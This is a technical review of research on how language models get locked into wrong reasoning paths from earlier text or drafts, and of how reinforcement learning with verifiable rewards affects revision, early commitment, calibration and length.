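Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models toward correct answers and away from likely continuations, or the models may have paid little attention to their earlier replies. The software deletes old traces from the conversation, and the new traces did not refer back to previous answers. Some other results favour the second explanation. A model without a thinking mode stayed accurate for longer when the researchers gave it only the most recent turns. Gemma 3 models still showed self-conditioning when they wrote out their steps and the earlier steps stayed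 in the conversation. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped some at first but did not solve the problem.

In path lock-in, though, the bad text is inside the current trace, where the model cannot set it aside so easily. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*. They let a model reason about a picture, added the sentence "Wait, let me check the image again", and swapped the picture for a similar one with a different correct answer. A model that really looked again should have changed its answer.

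Most models did not adjust when the picture changed, and the thinking models did worst. Compared with its accuracy when it saw only the second picture, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model lost 17.9 points in its ordinary version and 48.3 in its thinking version. Size did not help here either. The largest thinking model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 88.8 to 34.1 percent. The comparison between versions is not entirely fair, because thinking models tend to write longer traces, which leave more text about the old picture in their context. The test also differs from ordinary problems, where pictures don't change halfway through.

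The same 235-billion-parameter model recovered to 85.4 percent when a user's message, rather than its own sentence, prompted it to check the picture again. The old reasoning was still in the conversation, so that alone cannot have prevented the model from seeing the new picture. This result fits the idea that a model uses context to predict what kind of text comes next. In the middle of a trace, "let me check" may usually introduce a confirmation, whereas a user's request calls for a fresh reply.

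### Wrong drafts from other models

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on harder problems from 8 tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. For each task, they chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. They gave each model a problem with one or two full but wrong solutions (drafts) and asked it to check each draft before writing its own solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points when the prompt included a draft, a loss they call contextual drag.

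Most of these drafts came from other models. For each task, the researchers took them from the three open models that did best on it. GPT-OSS-20B was never among the three, so none of the drafts it received were its own, yet its performance drops were among the largest. Contextual drag therefore cannot be caused mainly by a model's tendency to stick to its own words.

The averages below cover 60 problems from four sets of competition mathematics. The last two columns come from variants of the experiment that Cheng and colleagues ran only on the open models.

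| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 62% | 71% |
| Nemotron-7B | 62% | 49% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 53% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 40% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 37% | 44% |
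| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only 2 or 3 points on average, and at most about 6 on any one set. Stronger models may resist bad context better, or these two may have found the mistakes easy to spot because the drafts they were given came from weaker models. A fairer test would give each model its own wrong solutions. Half of the published scores for Gemini 3 Pro also match those for Gemini 2.5 Pro to two decimal places, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

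Most of GPT-OSS-20B's 33-point loss comes from the instruction to check the draft. Without that instruction, it loses 11 points. At least on these problems, the model seems to do badly when it has to both check a draft and solve the problem, which is a different weakness from being misled by the draft.

Additional attempts did not make up for a bad draft. Given five attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, GPT-OSS-20B solved 83 percent of the problems without a draft and 40 percent with a bad one. When Cheng and colleagues had the same model repeatedly revise its own previous answer, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

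### Do the new mistakes resemble the old ones?

Accuracy could fall simply because the draft distracted the model, so Cheng and colleagues tested for resemblance using the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other.

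For example, the wrong draft (9 − 7) + (4 × 5) makes 22. Another wrong answer, (9 − 7) × (4 + 5), has a tree of the same shape and differs in two operations, so its distance from the draft is 2. The correct answer, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, has a differently shaped tree and is further away. A model that abandons 9 − 7 will usually produce a more distant answer than one that keeps it and tries new operations.

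Every model tested wrote answers that were closer, on average, to a wrong draft when it had seen the draft than when it had not. This held even when the researchers removed a sentence in the prompt allowing the model to reuse sound ideas. These results are good evidence of the resemblance that consistency pressure predicts and exposure bias does not. However, the average distance can fall because many answers borrow a little from the draft or because some copy nearly all of it. Only the first would show a subtle influence on the model's reasoning.

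### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

To test whether the models followed the drafts because they believed them, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that said several times that the draft's answer was incorrect. They conclude that such a warning is not enough, and the table supports this. But in the Nemotron and Qwen3 models, the warning recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy or more, which suggests that much of their loss came from believing the draft. The two GPT-OSS models did not benefit, and the larger one did much worse, perhaps because this prompt also required them to check the draft.

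On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the label rules out one option. The graduate-level science questions were also multiple-choice and offered the same hint, but all six models scored lower on them with the draft than without it.

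In runs where the model itself had correctly declared the draft wrong, the Nemotron models often did better than without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy on mathematics. Selecting these runs favours good results, since a model that has found the error has probably understood the problem. This makes GPT-OSS-20B's low accuracy more striking and the Nemotron models' improvement less surprising.

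### Training a model to start afresh

Training might teach a model to start again instead of following a draft it has rejected. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples with wrong drafts showed the model finding the error and then solving the problem with a reasoning trace it had originally written without any draft. The examples with correct drafts showed it accepting the answer.

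This raised the model's average accuracy with a wrong draft from 18 to 27 percent on the four mathematics sets, still far below the 51 percent it achieved with no draft. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for correct answers, raised the average to 21 percent. Both averages are well below the 40 percent that the untrained model reached when it was not asked to check the draft.

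The fine-tuning also reduced average accuracy when the draft was correct, from 73 to 48 percent, which is close to what the model had achieved with no draft. The model had apparently learned to rely less on all drafts, including correct ones. We would expect this tradeoff under the Bayesian account, because the same reliance on context that makes correct text helpful also makes incorrect text harmful.

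Cleaning up the draft before the model solves the problem worked better. In one method, the model first writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then keeps only the draft's steps that seem correct and fit the strategy. On the Game of 24, this brought all six models tested to within about 3 points of their accuracy without a draft. The method is less reliable on some other tasks and requires several extra runs of the model. A good part of its success may come from simply discarding most of the draft.

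### Repeating the same wrong answer

One wrong answer is weak evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, and several should be stronger evidence. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented conversations in which the user asks the same question repeatedly and the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time. The models then had to answer the question once more. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10 to 42 percent after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62 percent after five.

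The models often gave exactly the planted answer. On graduate-level science questions with four options, a model that ignored the conversation and chose randomly among the three wrong options would match the planted answer in a third of its mistakes. After two repetitions, 45 to 87 percent of mistakes matched, depending on the model. After ten, 75 to 99 percent did. The researchers had picked the planted answers at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they were already inclined to make. How reliably a model solved a question on its own also did little to predict whether it would resist the planted answer.

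However, a conversation like this is unusual. Ten identical exchanges with no objection from the user closely resemble a set of examples to imitate, and in-context learning normally requires a model to imitate such examples.

Nam and colleagues also found that a view's apparent source can affect whether models adopt it. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take sides on controversial claims, then showed them the opposite view. The models switched sides in 28 percent of replies when the conversation attributed that view to the assistant, and in 18 percent when it attributed the view to the user. The label had an effect even though the models had not written the text attributed to the assistant. On mathematics and programming problems, by contrast, a wrong suggestion from the user did at least as much harm as wrong answers attributed to the assistant.

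Consistency pressure can also narrow a model's choices when the earlier text is correct. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct but unusual solution to each of five programming problems, attributed to the assistant and repeated five times. On three of the problems, the model then gave the same solution in all 50 attempts. Without the sample, it had produced between 3 and 27 different solutions to those problems.

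As a remedy, Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the prompts during RLVR. The trained models resisted planted answers much better than models trained by ordinary RLVR, including on some tests outside the training. But this did not reliably help them correct their own mistakes over several attempts. Ignoring a planted error is enough when a model would have solved the problem anyway, but after its own failed attempt it must also find a better answer.

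### Cutting out the bad text

If a model continues down a wrong path because of what it has already written, removing that text should help it recover. Chen and colleagues tested this on failed traces from hard mathematics problems, using a language model given the correct answers to locate the first serious error in each trace. They then compared restarts from just before that error, from a later passage where the model had questioned or checked its own work, and from a random point. The table gives the share of restarts that reached the right answer.

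| Model | Cut before the error | Cut at a later check | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B succeeded more than two and a half times as often with the error removed as when it kept the error and continued from one of its own checks. The model and the problem were the same in both cases, which supports the idea that the error in the prefix made recovery harder.

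Still, 82.5 percent of its restarts failed even with the error removed. The models may have repeated the mistake, made a different one, or been unable to solve the problem at all. To know how much of the difficulty came from the prefix, we would also need their success rate on the same problems from scratch. If that rate is also about 17 percent, cutting the error removes nearly all of the prefix's harm, and most of these failures had little to do with lock-in.

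Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to predict, without access to the answer, where a trace had gone wrong and to restart it when recovery seemed unlikely. Across five benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 64.5 to 69.1 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.0 to 68.5 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 80.6 to 79.2 percent, possibly because some restarts discarded good reasoning. The method used about 31 percent more tokens than the ordinary attempts used for comparison, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

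### Reasoning without writing

Some experimental models do their extra reasoning without producing any text. If written words hold a model to its first idea, these latent reasoning models might revise their answers more easily. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each one.

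Cui and Ye ran Huginn for 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, but a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32 percent of cases. On a question about how to classify starfish, for example, "fish" led at first and "echinoderm" led later. In 72 percent of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

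The new answer was correct in 52 percent of reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a reversal than in those without, and conclude that revising made the model more accurate. But the questions that prompt a reversal may differ from the others in ways that also affect accuracy. Three passes out of 30 is also a low threshold for counting the model as committed to an answer.

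The study has no comparison model that writes out its reasoning, so it cannot show that writing makes reversals rarer. Models that do write also change their answers. Scalena and colleagues found that in many traces the model favoured another answer with some confidence before it settled on its final one. A fair comparison would give the same questions to a model that can reason with or without writing out its reasoning, and count its reversals in each mode.

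## Does reinforcement learning reward one confident path over checking and revising?

Rewarding correct answers pushes a model toward the approach that works most often, but also toward abandoning that approach when a check shows that it has failed. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliable the checks are, how often the model already revises when training begins, and how much text it can write. In experiments, training with this reward has multiplied the signs of revision in some models and eliminated them in others. It probably encourages early commitment on problems where the model does not already reason well more than rarely, but it does not discourage revision in general.

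### Two methods for one set of problems

Take a set of problems of which method A solves 60 percent and method B the other 40 percent, and a model that cannot tell which problem needs which method. If it picks A with probability q, its expected reward per attempt is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. Training therefore favours using A every time, although the model will then never solve 40 percent of the problems, however many attempts it makes. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the general point that maximising expected reward can leave a policy with most of its probability on single outputs.

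But the model can also try A, check the result and switch to B if the check rejects it, within one trace. Let d be the chance that the check rejects a wrong result and f the chance that it rejects a right one. This strategy succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4d.

| Strategy | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A or B at random | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A, then B if a perfect check rejects A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
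| The same, but the check rejects 75% of wrong results and 25% of right ones | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| The same, but the check rejects half of each | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Revision has a higher pass@1, which RLVR rewards, than always using A if the check is decent. With a useless check, it does no better than choosing a method at random. Revision breaks even with always using A when d is 1.5 times f, so a model that doubts its right answers nearly as often as its wrong ones will earn more reward if it stops doubting.

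Training can also reinforce useful revisions. If only B solves a problem, every attempt that stays with A fails. When one attempt in eight switches to B and succeeds, GRPO gives all its tokens an advantage of +2.65. But an attempt that happened to start with B would get the same advantage, so the reward does not favour revising over guessing right the first time.

### An argument that training needs no reflection

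*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) argues that standard reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to revise. It proves that a deterministic policy that never backtracks can earn the highest possible reward. Every training question has a fixed answer, so a model that sees the question often enough can learn to write that answer directly. A trace that contains a mistake and its correction reaches the same answer at best, and uses more tokens.

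Zhang and colleagues compare this with a policy that updates its beliefs as it goes, using a tree in which two successive forks lead to four possible answers. Each answer has a 1/4 chance of being right, and the solver can check an answer only by reaching it. A policy that always takes the same route succeeds 1/4 of the time. A policy that remembers its failures can rule out a wrong answer, return to the start and try another, so it always succeeds, after trying 2.5 answers on average. With T successive forks, the success rates are 1/2ᵀ and 1, which is why they describe the adaptive policy as exponentially better.

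Most of that advantage comes from the extra tries, not the memory. In the proof, the policy without memory can reach only one answer. If it could also return to the start and choose at random each time, it would find the right answer within four tries with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 percent. With ten forks there are 1,024 answers, and 1,024 random tries would succeed 63 percent of the time. The adaptive policy reaches 100 percent, but it may need all 1,024 tries.

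### Do the assumptions fit a language model?

In the tree, a policy without memory cannot distinguish its first visit to the start from its second, but a language model can because the failed attempt is still in its trace. A model that reads its whole prefix can therefore follow "try A, check, then try B" as an ordinary deterministic policy. Zhang and colleagues accept in a footnote that one could treat the full trace as the state, but reply that it would still lack a record of the rewards received.

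That reply creates a difficulty for their own comparison, because a model answering a new question receives no rewards along the way either. It has to judge for itself whether an answer is wrong. If it always recognised the right answer in the four-answer tree but also accepted each wrong one half the time, it would succeed in

(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) / 4 = 47 percent

of cases. This still beats 25 percent, but the benefit now depends on the quality of the check, as it did with the two methods.

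The claim that revision is worse than going straight to the answer also depends on some penalty for extra steps. Zhang and colleagues note that without one, a trace that corrects a mistake can be worth as much as a trace that never made it. They offer this as a partial explanation for the "aha moments" in reasoning models. They treat the absence of a penalty as non-standard, but ordinary RLVR is close to that case, because a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 30,000, as long as the trace fits within the length limit.

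Their claim about memorisation is better supported. When they trained a model with GRPO and limited its responses to 32 tokens, it learned to skip the reasoning and write only the answer. Its accuracy on the training questions eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new questions. So memorising can earn as much reward in training as reasoning does. The experiment cannot show that a model with room to reason would still memorise, since 32 tokens leave hardly any.

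Memorising also takes repetition. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for only about 1.6 passes through its questions. Like the model with two methods, a model that sees mostly new questions is uncertain which method will work, so revision can raise its expected reward.

### Training a model to eliminate hypotheses

Zhang and colleagues' method, BARL, is designed to reward useful exploration directly. For each training question, the model samples several traces, and BARL uses their answers as hypotheses. It then scores each step of a trace by how much the step helps under each hypothesis, giving less weight to hypotheses that the model assigns low probability or that conflict with the rewards so far.

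The first test of BARL was a toy task in which a small transformer had to write the digit in its prompt three times in a row. The training prompts were 0 and 1, and the test prompt was 2. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised 000 and 111 and failed on the new digit, while the one trained with BARL learned to try different triplets until one succeeded. But in the most successful version of BARL, the hypotheses rewarded during training were 000, 111 and 222, so the model had already practised the test answer.

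The gains on mathematics were much smaller. Averaged over four benchmarks, BARL beat GRPO by 1.9 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter one and 0.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A simpler method that only rewarded progress toward the right answer achieved much of the same gain on the Qwen models. But BARL needed up to 50 percent fewer tokens than GRPO to reach a given accuracy. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more reflective phrases than the BARL-trained one and was less accurate, so the benefit did not come from more frequent reflection.

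### Did outcome rewards create the reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence against the view that outcome rewards suppress revision. Its developers rewarded only correct answers and the required format, yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports that ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

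The timing of that spike is hard to interpret because the developers doubled the length limit at about step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The higher limit may have made longer checks worthwhile. Part of the rise in reflective words may also come from longer traces, which contain more words of every kind.

Models can show signs of reflection before any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote words such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found occasional self-reflection in a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, though far less than in its counterpart fine-tuned on R1's traces.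 *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models flawed reasoning followed by "Wait," and observed corrections consistently throughout pretraining. That prompt makes reflection much easier because the model does not have to initiate it.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's accuracy without teaching it to write "wait", a word that often signals checking or revising. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs from pretrained models that hardly ever used it, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of them the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens, although an unsuitable prompt format had lowered its starting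 score. Models usually picked up the word from training text instead. When developers fine-tuned 14 pretrained models that lacked the word on reasoning traces, 13 adopted it.

Once a model uses the word "Wait", reinforcement learning can make it more or less frequent. The released training run for OLMo-3 raised it from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per thousand tokens, but Kou and colleagues' version of GRPO, run from the same starting model, did not raise it. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces with many sentences beginning with "Wait", which brought it to 7.5 uses per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model did not write the word once in 3.1 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so training might just have favoured shorter text. But the word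 also nearly disappeared in a repeat run with a much higher limit.

These counts cover only the word "wait", and a model can revise without writing it. Kou and colleagues also looked for other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", and found that they did not replace it, but their search would have missed a plain "so B instead". A model can also write "wait" without revising anything. One that learned "Wait" from 512 correct traces may have had little to gain from it, in which case training with a useful reward should remove it.

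Another of their tests measures whether the model writes "wait" in response to actual errors. They took correct solution steps, inserted an arithmetic error into one copy, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote it after 47.1 percent of the errors and 19.9 percent of the error-free passages. After training, those rates rose to 73.7 and 25.4 percent. If every "wait" led to a switch of method in the two-method example, this change would raise pass@1 from 67 to 74 percent. Outcome rewards can evidently make a model better at noticing its mistakes, at least simple arithmetic ones, though it also raises more false alarms.

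*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that a model backtracked about 24 times per trace both before and after reinforcement learning, but after training more of the backtracking occurred in successful attempts and less in failed ones. The researchers conclude that training moved backtracking to problems the model could solve. The model may instead have begun to solve problems that had always required a lot of backtracking, which would move those traces from the failed group to the successful one without any change in how the model worked on them. Supervised fine-tuning cut backtracking to about 14 times per trace.

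### How early commitment develops in training

Gai and colleagues saw the opposite outcome when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with ordinary GRPO. At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only a final equation. In one case, when asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, it wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194, which is 504, and then repeated a closing tag dozens of times. A brief check might have revealed that moving the minus sign to the 278 would give the right answer.

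They then told a model that had lost the habit of writing out its reasoning during training to do so again. It solved 59 of 100 problems, compared with 98 for a model that had kept its reasoning through training. An automatic checker found 169 flaws in its traces and 2 in the other model's. Its confidence trajectories, which show how soon forced answers settle, were also much flatter. The restored reasoning seems to have had little to do with how the model chose its answers. But because the model was out of the habit, the quality of these traces is a poor guide to what it would have written had it never stopped.

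Gai and colleagues propose two factors to explain when training ends in early commitment. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate the model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it commits early. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model produces traces in which confidence builds gradually, before reinforcement learning has had much effect. In the two-method example, utility is like the extra reward from revising, and accessibility is like the share of early traces that try a second method.

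Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model samples, so it matters how often the model already revises. If one trace in ten contains a revision, a group of eight attempts includes at least one such trace 57 percent of the time. If only one in a thousand does, the figure drops to 0.8 percent, and training would rarely apply even a large reward for revising.

Gai and colleagues estimated utility by comparing the accuracy of two models, one trained with a bonus for gradual confidence and the other with a bonus for early confidence. They estimated accessibility from a model at an early stage of training. Of two Countdown tasks with similar utility, the one with higher accessibility produced less early commitment after training. Of two tasks with similar accessibility, the one with higher utility produced less early commitment. This evidence is suggestive at best, because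 there were only four tasks and they also differed in other ways.

Gai and colleagues found that harder problems encouraged early commitment, even though a quick guess seldom succeeds on them. As problems became harder, utility first rose and then fell, because the model eventually failed whichever way it reasoned. Accessibility fell throughout. On the hardest problems, the model so rarely reasoned its way to an answer that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

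Early commitment can also arise before reinforcement learning. Gai and colleagues tested pretrained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions and found that the larger the model, the greater the share of prematurely confident traces, even among correct answers alone. Some of this confidence may be justified, since larger models can answer more questions without working through them. Either way, a developer who finds early commitment after RLVR cannot attribute it to RLVR without also testing the model from before that training.

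### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Gai and colleagues then changed the reward to discourage early commitment. The procedure adds a few steps to GRPO.

1. Cut each trace at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and make the model answer ten times at each cut.
2. Record the share of these answers that are correct.
3. Multiply the six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 respectively, and add up the results.
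4. Multiply the total by a small constant and subtract it from the advantage of every token in the trace.

A negative total is therefore a bonus. Some invented traces show what the scheme favours:

| Trace | Correct share at the six cuts | Total | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence builds steadily | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 | Bonus |
| Right from the beginning | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | None |
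| Wrong throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None |
| Wrong, but close to right late in the trace | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | −0.29 | Bonus |
| Wrong after an early right answer | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | +0.69 | Penalty |

On hard Countdown problems, with four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100, pass@1 was 19.1 percent with ordinary GRPO and 61.1 percent with the new reward. The share of traces with reasoning flaws fell from 93.5 to 45.5 percent.

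This gain may not come entirely from less early commitment, because the scheme also gives partial credit. A failed trace gets a bonus if the model could have given the right answer at some point in the second half of the trace, as in the fourth row of the table. The new reward can therefore distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt even when all eight attempts at a problem fail, whereas ordinary GRPO provides no training signal in that case.

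Gai and colleagues isolated the preference for gradual over early confidence by applying the change only to traces that ended in the right answer, which removed the partial credit. Accuracy still rose by 24.0 points, a little over half of the full gain.

Both gains may be overstated. Gai and colleagues elsewhere report about 30 percent accuracy for ordinary GRPO on these problems, which would reduce the full gain from 42 points to about 31. The model trained with ordinary GRPO also solved only 24.0 percent of the problems with 128 attempts at each, barely more than with one. It apparently gave nearly the same answer every time, so a large part of the improvement may come from avoiding an unusually bad training run.

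The adjustment was also tiny on these problems. The constant was 0.01, so the largest possible bonus was 0.009, compared with an ordinary advantage of +1.73 for a correct answer when two attempts in eight succeed. Such a small term should matter most in groups where all attempts fail, but the correct-only version adds nothing there. Its 24-point gain is therefore puzzling, and repeated training runs would help show how much of it is reliable.

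Gains elsewhere were smaller. Accuracy rose from 79.2 to 81.4 percent on easier Countdown problems, by 2.9 to 5.8 points on science questions, and from 32.2 to 35.1 percent on hard mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, pass@64 rose from 36.7 to 43.3 percent, or two more problems out of 30.

The method seems to help, and the correct-only test is reasonable evidence that early commitment itself was part of the problem. But this does not show that the models learned to revise. Confidence also rises gradually in a trace that works through a calculation without a wrong turn, and that trace gets the same bonus as one that tries a bad approach and recovers.

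### Do right-or-wrong rewards make models overconfident?

Overconfidence could be one way RLVR leads to premature commitment, because a model that is too sure of its first answer will seldom switch to another. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, while an admission of uncertainty earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that this reward scheme encourages overconfident guessing. It also reports that RLVR substantially worsened calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, on tasks unlike those in training.

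*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence on AIME 2024 during GRPO training, with the model's thinking mode off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model's confidence also became more uniform and stayed too high even on wrong answers.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced one form of overconfidence to a particular step in GRPO, the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their models had to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and earned the logarithm of the probability they had given to what actually happened. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8, and a group contains two predictions, 0.8 and 0.9. If the outcome is "yes", the bolder prediction earns 0.12 more. If it is "no", the bolder prediction earns 0.69 less. On average, 0.9 does worse:

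0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.04.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, with one prediction at +1 and the other at −1. The bolder prediction then gets an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training favours it. The division removes the information that being confidently wrong loses more reward than being confidently right gains.

In a simulation with 20 types of question, GRPO drove predictions to the lowest or highest value available, with an average calibration error of 0.24. Without the division, the error was 0.002, and two other reinforcement learning algorithms did about as well. The results were similar when Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene experiments. Classification accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

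This explanation doesn't directly apply to mathematics, where the answer is fixed and the reward doesn't depend on a stated probability. The division also doesn't always increase confidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, shows that when there are several possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the predictions or shift probability between outcomes.

Developers can train for calibration as well as correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model state a confidence with its answer and adds a reward for stating it accurately. One standard way to do this is to deduct the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, the average deduction is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.3 and 0.57 for 0.9, so the model gets more reward for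 stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reads the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that directly. Accuracy and calibration improved together on mathematics and programming, so greater accuracy doesn't require overconfidence.

Good calibration does not guarantee revision. If method A is right 60 percent of the time, a model that always uses it and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it never tries method B. Calibration helps within a trace only if low confidence in the current result leads the model to check or revise it before answering.

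### When length has a price

Many developers also penalise long traces because they are expensive to generate. This penalty can make revision reduce the total reward even when it improves accuracy. In the two-method model where the check rejects 75 percent of wrong results and 25 percent of right ones, B is right two-thirds of the time when the check rejects A's result, and A is right the remaining third. Switching to B therefore gains a third of a reward on average, and if the penalty for B's extra tokens is larger than that, keeping A's answer earns more. With a perfect check, switching would gain a full reward, so it would still be worthwhile under a much larger penalty.

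A fixed length penalty can remove reasoning altogether. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that recommends search queries, reports that continued pressure for brevity eliminated the reasoning phase before the model could do without it. A length penalty favors short responses whether the case was easy or the model guessed.

Other length penalties are designed to spare useful reasoning. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only traces that approach the length limit, and weakens the penalty for correct answers to problems the model rarely solves. In the simplest version of its formula, a correct answer to a problem solved in a quarter of attempts receives a quarter of the full penalty. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that penalising length only in correct answers can make training more stable, but calls the reason an open question. One possibility is that penalising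 long wrong answers teaches the model to give up quickly on hard problems.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) comes closest to protecting revision, by penalising only the tokens after the first correct answer in a trace. If a model tries approach A, finds its result wrong and switches to B, the detour isn't penalised. But if A's result was right, the tokens used to confirm it are penalised. Because the outcome of a check isn't available until the model runs it, this penalty may still discourage some checks that would have caught a mistake.

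## Where in a solution does reinforcement learning narrow the choices?

In the small models studied most closely, RLVR narrows the choices mainly at the start of a solution. After training, these models rarely use a different opening, but they can still finish many solutions that have one. Some models keep varied openings through RLVR. This narrowing is a separate fault from path lock-in, because a model may open every attempt the same way and still go back when the opening fails. In maze experiments, RLVR made models take fewer routes but back out of dead ends more often.

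### How a rare opening stays rare

Suppose a model begins a problem with opening A with probability p, and with opening B otherwise. Training changes p through its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is

p(1 − p) × (success rate of A − success rate of B).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two openings are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 1 percent. At 1 percent, the model samples the rare opening so seldom that it has little effect on training. Zhou and Li derive a version of this formula for any number of openings.

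For a short run, let A succeed 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, start both at a probability of 50 percent, and let each update add the gradient to the log-odds. B falls to 10 percent after about 66 updates and to 1 percent after about 540. Now suppose that the model's arithmetic improves, so that B succeeds 80 percent of the time while A stays at 60. B has the same 20-point lead that A had before, but its recovery depends on how rare it has become:

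| Probability of B when it becomes the better opening | Updates until it is back at 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 66 |
| 1% | about 540 |
| 0.1% | about 5,100 |

These figures assume that every update follows the exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and an opening with a probability of 1 percent is missing from most groups of eight attempts, just as rare revisions are.

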